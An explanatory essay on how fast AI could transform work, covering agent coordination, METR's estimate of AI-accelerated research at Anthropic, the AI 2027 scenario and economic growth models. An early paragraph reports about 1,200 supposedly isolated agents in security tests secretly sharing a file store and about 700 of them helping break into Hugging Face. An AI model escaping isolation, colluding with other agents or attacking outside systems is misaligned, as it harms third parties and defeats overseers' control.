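Agents have improved a lot since the 2025 tests, so those failure rates are probably out of date. It is also unclear how much better people would do on the same measures. The human coordination scores in the example are assumptions, and ten times as many people rarely produce ten times as much either.

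One of the paper's examples even suggests that agents can coordinate quite well. During security tests in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a shared store of files and used it to exchange 70,000 messages. About 700 of them then helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues treat this as a failure because the agents shared false beliefs about how the test was scored and neglected their assigned tasks. But a joint break-in by 700 agents takes some coordination. The agents may have been better at working together than at following instructions, and an employer would need them to do both.

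If poor coordination is what holds AI back, employment could stay steady and then fall abruptly. In one version of the example, AI's task skills stay constant while its coordination improves. All 12 specialists keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85, when firms made up only of AI agents become cheaper than firms of people and all 12 lose their jobs at once. A real economy would probably change less suddenly, because firms have different costs and would reach that point at different times.

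Imas expects AI to affect wages before employment. In Imas's example economy, everyone stays employed when an AI as good as the average person arrives, but specialists' pay falls by 30% because firms can rent copies of the AI for the price of computing. So far, the number of jobs for beginners has fallen more than their pay, which is down by only 4.2% in affected occupations, according to 新智元. Wages adjust freely in the model, but many real employers find it easier to hire fewer people than to lower wages.

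### What would tell the explanations apart?

New companies are a useful test because they have no old procedures to redesign. If slow organisations were the whole explanation, some start-ups should by now be doing with five people what their established rivals do with 50. Start-ups built around AI have only about 25% fewer staff than their peers, according to 新智元. This modest difference suggests that AI lacks some abilities even where nobody resists using it, but it may also reflect the laws and cautious customers that start-ups face like everyone else.

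Radiology is better evidence for slow institutions. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. The profession is still expected to grow for decades, and Narayanan says the reason doesn't seem to be any known skill at which radiologists beat AI. Poor coordination between AI agents is also an unlikely reason, because reading a scan doesn't take a team of them. But AI that does well on stored scans may still do worse in a busy hospital, as the sepsis tool did.

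The timing of use after a new release may be the most informative evidence about what causes the lag. If AI lacks a needed ability, use should jump within months of the release of a model that has it, even at firms that have changed nothing else. If organisations are the limit, people should keep finding more uses for an old model years after its release. Researchers could check this at firms that keep the same model for a long time. They could also measure how output grows as firms add agents. If twice as many agents did twice as much work and firms still kept their staff, coordination would no longer explain the lag.

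The two explanations may partly overlap. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes agents that bid for the chance to act, earn or lose virtual money depending on what they contribute, and gradually learn to specialise and coordinate. If better rules can get existing models to do this, some of what looks like missing ability is due to a lack of suitable management methods, which people would have to invent, test and spread like any others.

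Narayanan has named evidence that would count against the speed limits. In the conversation with Cotra, he accepted that training on games or convincing simulations might carry over to open-ended work. He also said it would be "super convincing" if a small team built an agent that could reliably plan a wedding, even slowly and at great expense. When Cotra asked about AI companies letting their own systems lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money, he said that would substantially change his views. Agents at Anthropic already work far more hours than its employees, but that doesn't show how many such decisions the company leaves to them.

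### Is AI like electricity?

Within two years of ChatGPT's release, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but Narayanan says this use came to only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Many people reject the comparison with electricity because AI has spread so fast. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Generative AI also spread faster than personal computers, which 20% of adults had adopted within three years of their arrival. But trying a free website is a much smaller commitment than buying a computer.

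Narayanan and Kapoor added that ChatGPT took about another year to go from 100 million users to 200 million, which suggested that the most curious people had signed up first. That argument is much weaker now, since OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025. The argument about hours has held up better, because AI use still fills only a small part of the working week. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects that surveys of adults leave out businesses that build AI into their own software, and probably miss the heaviest users.

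AI also spreads over existing networks, so a company can release a new model to every phone and laptop in a day, whereas electricity needed power stations, cables and motors. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has made diffusion only slightly faster, because people still have to change how they work. They say it feels much faster because people now have to decide about each new use as soon as they hear of it.

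By David's dates, factories made almost no use of electricity for the first 17 years and took about 20 more to get halfway to full adoption. If AI skipped the first period and the second took as long as it did for electricity, a rough estimate is that the large gains would arrive around 2042, 20 years after ChatGPT's release. That date is probably too late, because factory owners spent part of the second period waiting for cheaper power and for old buildings to wear out, and most offices have less to replace.

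Programming has already changed much faster than that. *AI is Not Normal Technology* notes that engineers at some companies now write very little code by hand, and that Claude Code has written about 90% of its own code. Programmers face few of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, because they keep most of the relevant information in files, can test their work automatically and rarely need a licence. Their experience suggests how fast other desk work could change with the same advantages, which medicine and law mostly lack.

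The most serious difference from electricity is that AI can act by itself, while a motor could not plan a new factory. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that AI might adapt to existing jobs, so firms might not have to redesign those jobs as they did for earlier technology. An agent could study how staff handle exceptions and write the software that connects old systems. In the J-curve example, if agents did nine of the 10 weekly hours of redesign, the firm's output would dip to 99 instead of 90.

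Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits lie outside AI systems, so better technology can't remove them. An agent can draft a new procedure, but it can't authorise itself to use it, accept legal liability or persuade two managers to merge their departments. It is unclear whether far more capable AI could get around such obstacles. Firms that take more risks could also win customers from cautious ones, as Uber did from taxi companies. That is easier in ride-hailing than in surgery or auditing, where customers want somebody to be accountable.

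The two sides disagree less about the next ten years than their titles suggest. *AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. It disagrees with them mainly about what AI will eventually become, and it treats slow adoption as evidence about the institutions adopting AI, but not as much evidence about AI itself.

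## Could AI that speeds up AI research overcome these delays?

AI that speeds up AI research could remove many of the delays caused by missing abilities, scarce specialists and the work of connecting AI to old systems. It could not by itself remove the need for clinical trials, new laws, construction or public consent. Anthropic already seems to be improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, but the company has withheld most of the evidence. The speed-up may not keep growing, because AI still does poorly at open-ended research, and experiments take time and computing power.

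### From writing code to running factories

AI researchers, like other programmers, face few of the obstacles that slow the use of AI in other desk work. If AI does the research that produces better AI, each improvement could speed up the next. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and it is the main reason some people expect AI to go from a useful tool to doing most desk work within a few years.

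In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) presented the argument as a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. They considered 2027 the most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later. The story follows algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that produce a more capable model with the same computing power.

| Stage in the story | Algorithmic progress, compared with no help from AI | What has to be true |
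|---|---|---|
| AI helps researchers write code (early 2026) | 1.5 times as fast | Coding takes up much of their time |
| AI outdoes the best programmers (March 2027) | 4 times | AI can go on to learn which experiments are worth running |
| AI outdoes the best AI researchers (September 2027) | 50 times | More thinking can partly make up for limited computing power |
| AI outdoes experts at all desk work (end of 2027) | Faster still | Skill at AI research leads to skill in other fields |
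| AI directs the building of robots and factories (2028) | | Governments and companies let it |

The speed-ups in the table are small relative to the amount of AI labour behind them. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its programming AI, yet algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as normal because coding is just one part of research. By September, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of an AI that is better at research than any human and thinks about 50 times as fast, but a shortage of computing power for experiments limits progress to 50 times its normal pace.

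The move to physical work depends on politics as well as engineering. In the story, rivalry between the US and China leads both governments to set up special zones where AI-run factories are exempt from most of the usual rules.

If the five stages were independent and each had an 80% chance of happening as described, the chance of all five happening would be about 33%. The real odds are harder to work out because the stages affect each other. AI that could choose good experiments would also help with whatever was holding up the later stages, and a failure at one stage might only delay the rest.

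### How fast is Anthropic improving its models?

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the data included test scores for unreleased models, but the team did not ask to use the models themselves. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

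The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only some of the uncertainty. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies.

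METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) as the cause of the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagree about the cause, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

#### What Anthropic redacted

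Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that METR found no bottleneck holding back progress. Outsiders can't check this finding, though it matters more for the future than the doubling does.

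METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it needs companies' goodwill to get this kind of access again. That might make it reluctant to criticise them, although it did criticise Anthropic's public account of the acceleration. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private estimate was just below two, according to Brinsa, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

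#### A late jump instead of a growing one?

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a blogger's thread that continued after METR's report, offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company may therefore have sped up once, for the same reason, with Anthropic a year or so behind. AI agents can't have caused OpenAI's speedup, because in 2024 they weren't good enough to help much with AI research.

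This could also explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic's progress should stay at its new speed if nostalgebraist is right, but keep getting faster if AI is driving it. Another year of scores would help show which explanation is right.

Another possible explanation is a one-time jump when Anthropic began training its larger Mythos models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could fit this explanation but argues that the unreleased ones rule it out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate also fits quite well. Some lasting acceleration therefore seems likely, but the public data leave a lot of doubt about how much of it is due to AI.

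### What does a doubling mean for researchers?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Models improve because companies use more training compute and because they find better algorithms. Suppose each used to account for half of the progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double:

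½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2

Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two are about equally important, so the pace of progress rises with the square root of researchers' speed. Tripling the pace would then require researchers to work nine times as fast. Good ideas also become harder to find as research advances, so Cotra roughly estimates that researchers would need to work ten times as fast.

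In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster. This is close to Cotra's figure, but the staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treats the result as very loose evidence.

A simple time budget gives a similar answer for today but a very different one for later. Suppose researchers spend 70% of a project on reading, coding and writing, and wait for experiments during the other 30%. If AI makes the 70% ten times faster and the waiting stays the same, the whole project becomes

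1 / (0.3 + 0.7/10) = 2.7 times faster.

Speeding up the 70% can make the whole project at most 3.3 times faster. Under Cotra's assumption that extra thinking can always replace some computing power, there is no such limit.

| Speed of researchers' own work | Whole project, if the 30% can't shrink | Whole project, under Cotra's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.7 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 3.3 times | 10 times |
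| 1,000 times | 3.3 times | 32 times |

The two calculations are hard to tell apart at tenfold, roughly where Cotra thinks Anthropic is now. Whether a much larger speed-up is possible depends on how much researchers can reduce the number and size of experiments by thinking better. A good researcher can drop a bad idea before testing it, or test it on a small model first, but some problems appear only in a full-sized training run.

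### Can AI choose the right experiments?

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how much computing power better "experimental research taste" can save, meaning the ability to design experiments and interpret the results. They tested AIs on eight new AI research problems. In each run, the AI proposed experiments and a separate programming agent, the same one every time, carried them out with a budget of 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The AIs' results were compared with the best attempt on each problem by 24 human experts, who had the same programming agent and budget.

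If an AI needs 20 hours of computing to match a result that took the expert 40, its score is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts, whose pay accounts for most of the difference. The best models' scores doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and have doubled about every three months since.

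In the time budget above, a score of 2.3 would cut the time spent waiting for experiments from 30% of the original total to 13%. The whole project would then go 1 / (0.13 + 0.07) = 5 times as fast, instead of 2.7 times.

The result probably doesn't carry over neatly to the largest training runs. TasteVal's experiments need only one chip, and scoring a solution usually takes less than ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, two Claude models' scores fell by roughly half, though four problems are too few to measure the drop precisely. The final quality of the models' solutions has doubled about every 15 months throughout, with no acceleration. AI is quickly getting better at reaching a good answer with less computing power, but its ability to find better answers is improving more slowly.

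None of the 540 AI solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a new idea. Most combined known methods or adjusted their settings. The human experts' solutions contained no new ideas either, so the problems may not have required any. AI was worse than the best experts at judging whether a small improvement was real. Those experts first measured how much the results varied by chance, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

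TasteVal also gives the AI a problem to solve, whereas researchers have to decide which problems are worth solving and when to give up on an approach. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the first studies from a project called CRUX, which tested more of this work. Agents received the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, along with six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and additional computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's version as if for a leading conference.

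Both reviewers rejected the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had reviewed the literature, fixed faulty computers and run hundreds of experiments with almost no human help. They began with ideas similar to the original authors' but dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers found serious faults, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing course, and both spent less than half of their budget for running the model.

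Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have overtaken, but a repeat of one study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways. More recent papers seem to have the same weakness. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two AI reviewers gave five AI-written papers high marks for correctness but lower marks for novelty, and neither clearly recommended any of them for a conference's main programme.

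CRUX's and METR's findings are compatible because AI can greatly speed up research without being able to do a whole project. METR reports that AI can't yet independently make very important contributions to the central parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it soon might. The agents' failures are therefore stronger evidence against the later stages of *AI 2027* than against a doubling today.

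The AI reviewers in CRUX also noticed many of the faults the human reviewers raised. If AI can reliably recognise good research, companies could use its judgements to train AI to do better research. But both papers were bad, so the test can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

### Why the AI Futures Project now expects 2027

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast. A rough calculation gives the same number. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the increase, the speedup from AI alone is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7.

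Their main forecast is about a Superhuman AI Researcher, meaning AI that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers working without AI. All of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027. In August, even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which would be better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, will arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by a substantial amount.

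The group used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's speed-up for each point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
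| Keep only the simulated futures that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |

The five dates are close together, but they are not independent evidence. Most of the methods rely heavily on data from one company, and METR's estimate was the biggest reason for the change.

The simulations are the least convincing. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the chance that AI would speed up progress this much by November was less than 4% in the group's model. Keeping only the simulations that match this speedup means relying on rare cases from a model whose forecast had just been far off. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge this and say they couldn't reach strong conclusions about what went wrong.

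Forecasts like these also depend heavily on how much AI speeds people up today. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described a simple way to predict when AI could replace a company's human programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that AI could replace them once it made coding 20 times as fast. The gain therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the predicted date was May 2028.

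If the starting point were 12 times, as in the Anthropic polls, the gain would only have to grow from 11 to 19, which would take about four months. The polls covered all of the staff's work, not just coding, but the example shows that an imprecise estimate of today's gain can shift a forecast by more than a year.

Results on TasteVal could also bring the forecast dates forward. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the recent rate of improvement on TasteVal into the group's August model, the chance that better research taste alone would make progress accelerate without further help rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes the trend will continue and apply to research at the largest companies.

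*TasteVal* also calculates that if AI directed every experiment and no money went to human researchers, algorithmic progress would sustain itself under most of the assumptions tested. If a third of research spending still went to people, it would sustain itself only under the more favourable assumptions, and never if experiments took more than about 30% of spending. A few tasks that only people can do might therefore be enough to keep that progress from sustaining itself.

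### Which delays could very capable AI remove?

An AI better than every AI researcher would not automatically be a good lawyer or hospital manager, because success in those jobs is harder to check than in AI research. But it could work directly on the abilities it still lacks, including the ability to keep learning on the job.

If AI becomes better than experts at all desk work, it could do most of the work of fitting itself into organisations and give small firms the specialist advice they often can't find or afford.

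A hospital might need 18 months to introduce an AI system: nine to connect it to existing software, three to train staff and six to get approval. If AI cut the connection work from nine months to one, the hospital would be ready in ten months. To go much faster, it would have to shorten the training or the approval.

AI could also take over much of management, such as planning work, checking results and passing information between teams. The people in charge would have to agree, and many would give up part of their own jobs. New companies could avoid this by starting with AI managers, though in banking or medicine they would need a licence before serving anyone.

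Clinical trials are harder to speed up. If a cancer drug is supposed to help patients live two years longer, researchers have to wait to see whether it does. AI could still help by picking better drugs to test. Around nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If AI chose drugs well enough for half of them to succeed, the same number of trials would produce five times as many new drugs, even if no trial became shorter.

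People can also shorten the process when they want to badly enough. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, whereas new vaccines had typically taken about ten years. Companies overlapped stages of testing normally run one after another, governments paid for factories before the results were in, and the virus was so widespread that the trials quickly had enough cases. Years of earlier research on the underlying methods helped, but much of the time saved came from decisions about money and risk. AI could have advised on those decisions, but people would still have had to make them.

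The same is true of law. Kapoor and colleagues treat bans on legal advice from AI as an example of resistance that impedes progress. A very capable AI could draft a better rule in minutes and predict its effects, but a legislature or court would still have to adopt it. Those who expect superintelligence to overcome such obstacles can answer that it would be extremely persuasive, or would find ways to get the same results within existing law. That may be true, but a government that noticed AI steering its decisions would have a strong reason to restrict it.

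Construction has physical limits as well as legal ones. Concrete takes about 28 days to reach its rated strength, and large electrical transformers have recently taken two years or more to arrive. Better design and planning would avoid many of the delays that occur when one trade waits for another, but would not by themselves supply the workers, materials or permits. Robots can help with the labour only once companies have built enough of them.

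Countries with looser rules on trials, construction or professional licences could benefit sooner and put pressure on the rest, as the special zones do in *AI 2027*. But public consent could become harder to win as AI improves, because most voters would have a reason to object to a system that can do everyone's job rather than just assist with office work. Some of the people closest to the technology already want to slow it down. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause in response to their own forecast, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asked the industry in September to improve AI more slowly.

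## What do economic models say happens as AI takes over more tasks?

Economists' estimates of AI's economic effect range from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to an economy that grows 15% a year by 2030. Their models work in similar ways, so most of the range comes from the inputs: how many tasks AI takes over, how much it saves on each, and how much the remaining tasks slow down everything else. The models are useful for working out how much work AI would have to take over before growth, pay and employment changed a lot, but they don't predict how capable AI will be in 2036.

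### Multiplying four numbers

If cleaning makes up 10% of a hotel's costs and becomes 30% cheaper, the hotel's total costs fall by 3%. Economists can similarly estimate a country's gain in total factor productivity by roughly multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. This method, known as Hulten's theorem, is accurate when the changes are small.

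Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to AI, using inputs from 2024. The calculation splits each of the two numbers in two:

gain = tasks exposed to AI × share of those where AI pays × labour cost saved × labour's share of costs

With Acemoglu's figures, this is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or a gain of 0.66% over ten years. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put their own figures into the same formula and got ten times as much. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator, compares the two:

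| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Exposed tasks where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Labour cost saved on those tasks | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

The top two rows alone account for a 6.5-fold difference. Acemoglu's 20% comes from a study that rated whether a language model could save a lot of time on each task. Aghion and Bunel's 60% comes from one that looked at the abilities each job requires, and is near the top of the 18.5% to 68% range they found. The 23% is an estimate of how often American firms would save money by using AI for visual tasks, at the computing prices of the time. Aghion and Bunel assume that computing gets 22% cheaper each year, which raises the share to about 50% in ten years. If it got 50%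 cheaper each year, the share would reach about 80%.

Some of Acemoglu's inputs now look too low. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2026, tasks for which people already made significant use of Claude accounted for about 14% of American work, even with only half weight given to uses where Claude assists a person. Acemoglu's exposure figure of 20% for the whole decade leaves little room for growth. Mertens and colleagues found that AI could save at least 10% of the time spent on 63% of US work tasks, a fairly low bar but a share close to Aghion and Bunel's. Acemoglu also held computing prices fixed for a decade, which was doubtful even in 2024. His 27% saving comes from early chat assistants, which could not work through a long task alone as agents now do.

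Acemoglu's result has held up better than its inputs, because people use AI for so little of what it can do. The first two inputs imply that AI will be used for 4.6% of the economy's tasks after ten years. Korinek and colleagues estimate that it was used for 1.4% in mid-2026, and any effect on national productivity is still small.

A more basic limitation is that the formula can't predict a transformed economy unless it assumes much larger savings. Even if AI handled every task in the economy, a 27% saving on labour costs, which make up 53.5% of total costs, would raise productivity by only 14%. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu's paper sets aside the most important ways in which AI could affect the economy, including new ideas. Aghion and Bunel say their own estimate may be too low because it also leaves out new ideas, or too high because a few large companies control the data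 and computing power that AI needs.

Aghion and Bunel also estimated AI's effect by comparing it with earlier technologies. If AI raised productivity as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, annual growth would be 1.3 percentage points higher. If it matched the American computer boom of 1996–2007, growth would be 0.8 points higher. Both estimates are above the 0.68 points a year that their formula gives.

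### Why the remaining tasks matter so much

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, argues that in much of the economy, some tasks hold back the rest. He calls these tasks "weak links", according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal, called an O-ring, had gone stiff in the cold, and the flight would have failed even if everything else on the shuttle had been perfect. Similarly, a desktop computer today has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive, because the user still has to decide what to compute.

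The harmonic mean is a simple way to represent weak links. Suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks and ten workers, one on each, and every task's output is 1. Total output is

10 / (1/1 + 1/1 + … + 1/1) = 1.

AI then takes over five of the tasks and does unlimited amounts of them at no cost. Those five terms fall to zero, but output only doubles, to 10/5 = 2, because the other five tasks still have one worker each. If the five displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, each of those has two workers and an output of 2. Total output is then 10 / (5 × ½) = 4.

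If AI does nine of the ten tasks, output is 10 when the displaced workers stay idle and 100 when all ten workers move to the last task. In general, if AI does a share s of the tasks, output is 1/(1 − s) when displaced workers stay idle and 1/(1 − s)² when they move to the remaining tasks.

The harmonic mean assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Elasticity measures how far people switch towards things that get cheaper. At 0.5, a price cut of 10% leads people to buy only about 5% more, so they spend less on that item than before. At 0.2, they barely switch at all and the weak links matter more:

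| Tasks AI does for free | Elasticity 0.5, workers stay put | Elasticity 0.5, workers move | Elasticity 0.2, workers stay put | Elasticity 0.2, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.005 | 1.03 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.19 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 1.8 | 18 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 3.2 | 316 |

Software is about 2% of the US economy, so the top row shows roughly what free, unlimited software would be worth. Nearly all of the gain comes from automating the later tasks. With workers moving and an elasticity of 0.5, automating the first half of the tasks adds 3 to output and automating the next 40% adds 96. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will speed up a lot only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Growth could therefore look ordinary for years even while AI does a great deal of work.

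In every row, output depends heavily on whether displaced workers find work in the remaining tasks. Jones's essay, as Conversable Economist reports it, estimates that replacing all cognitive labour, about half of what goes into production, would raise GDP by 19%. That matches the table's figure for an elasticity of 0.2 when displaced workers don't move to other tasks. If they did, output would more than double.

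#### How strong are the weak links?

Nobody has measured the elasticity well. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which goes back to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and they note that other estimates are above 1. The choice can outweigh everything else in a model. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* describes an estimate by Barnett in which AI in effect multiplies the remote workforce by 1,000, and about 34% of tasks can be done remotely. Output then rises 300-fold if the elasticity is 10, but only 1.5- to 3-fold if it is 0.5.

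Past automation suggests that people don't readily switch to whatever gets cheaper. Computing has become vastly cheaper, yet computers' share of US GDP has stayed between about 2% and 3% since 1985, according to slides by Jones (2025). If people switched readily, that share should be large by now.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, used 70 years of American data to build a fuller model, in which automation also speeds up research. They estimate that 87% of productivity growth since 1950 would not have happened if machines had taken over no more tasks after that year. Automation contributed so much because machines improve quickly, while people improve slowly. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until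 around 2060. The historical data are less reliable than the equations, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks had been automated and when, a step they call "heroic".

In an earlier draft, output was only 4% higher by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, uses that number to show how far economists are from AI researchers, who expect large effects within decades or even years. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, attributes Jones's slow growth almost entirely to the assumed elasticity of 0.2 and argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links themselves are automated. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagree more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about the pace of AI progress.

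The objection is mathematically correct, since a task that AI does for free doesn't limit output, but it is weaker for the next ten years. Even if AI could do all desk work by 2030, people would still do most building, nursing and repair work for some time, because there will be too few capable robots. Past machines were specialised, so history may be a poor guide to how soon a general system could do the last few cognitive tasks.

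### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues combine the task formula with weak links and add a labour market. Their model divides American workers between cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, which have 62% of the jobs, and all other occupations. In the model, AI affects only the cognitive occupations.

The calculation begins by multiplying the share of tasks that AI can affect by how often people use it for them. If AI can affect 30% of tasks and people use it 40% of the time, it is involved in 12% of the economy's work. AI helps people do some of that work and replaces them in the rest. When it replaces someone, the whole wage for the task moves from workers to the owners of machines, even if the machine is only slightly cheaper. Some new tasks also appear for people to do. Employers who need fewer cognitive workers cut pay slowly, so they also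 lay people off, and those people need time to find jobs in other occupations.

These are the assumptions for the start of 2030:

| Assumption | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks AI affects (14% in mid-2026) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for them (10% in mid-2026) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work that involves AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
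| How often AI replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for every four automated | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the extreme scenario, 30% of all work is almost half of today's cognitive work. The results are as follows:

| Result at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
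| Labour share of income | 60% | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | | +1.1% | +5.9% | +34% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest scenario would be hard to notice. In the substantial one, growth would be faster than in the best year of the dot-com boom, and the labour share would fall almost as far in about four years as it did in the four decades after 1980. The extreme scenario has no precedent in American history. Nearly all of the change in each scenario comes after 2027, so another quiet year would be weak evidence about which one is closest.

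Pay rises fastest for electricians, cleaners and others whose work AI can't do, because demand for that work rises as the economy gets richer and few people are free to do it. But workers as a whole gain nothing from the extra output in the extreme scenario. They receive 45% of an economy that is 32% larger, which is about the same amount as the 60% they would receive without AI. Owners of capital receive 81% more. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would keep cognitive workers' income at the level it would have reached without AI.

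The Anthropic Institute published the study, and Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) identifies two of its five authors, Anton Korinek and Peter McCrory, as Anthropic economists. A company that sells AI benefits if people believe AI could add a third to GDP, though it has less to gain from forecasts of mass unemployment. The study doesn't assign probabilities to its scenarios, and its equations are public, so anyone can change the inputs. MIT Stone Center has added the equations to its calculator, where the substantial scenario adds 0.51 percentage points a year to productivity growth, less than Aghion and Bunel expected in 2024. GDP rises by more than productivity because firms also build far more machines and data centres.

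### How well do the assumptions hold up?

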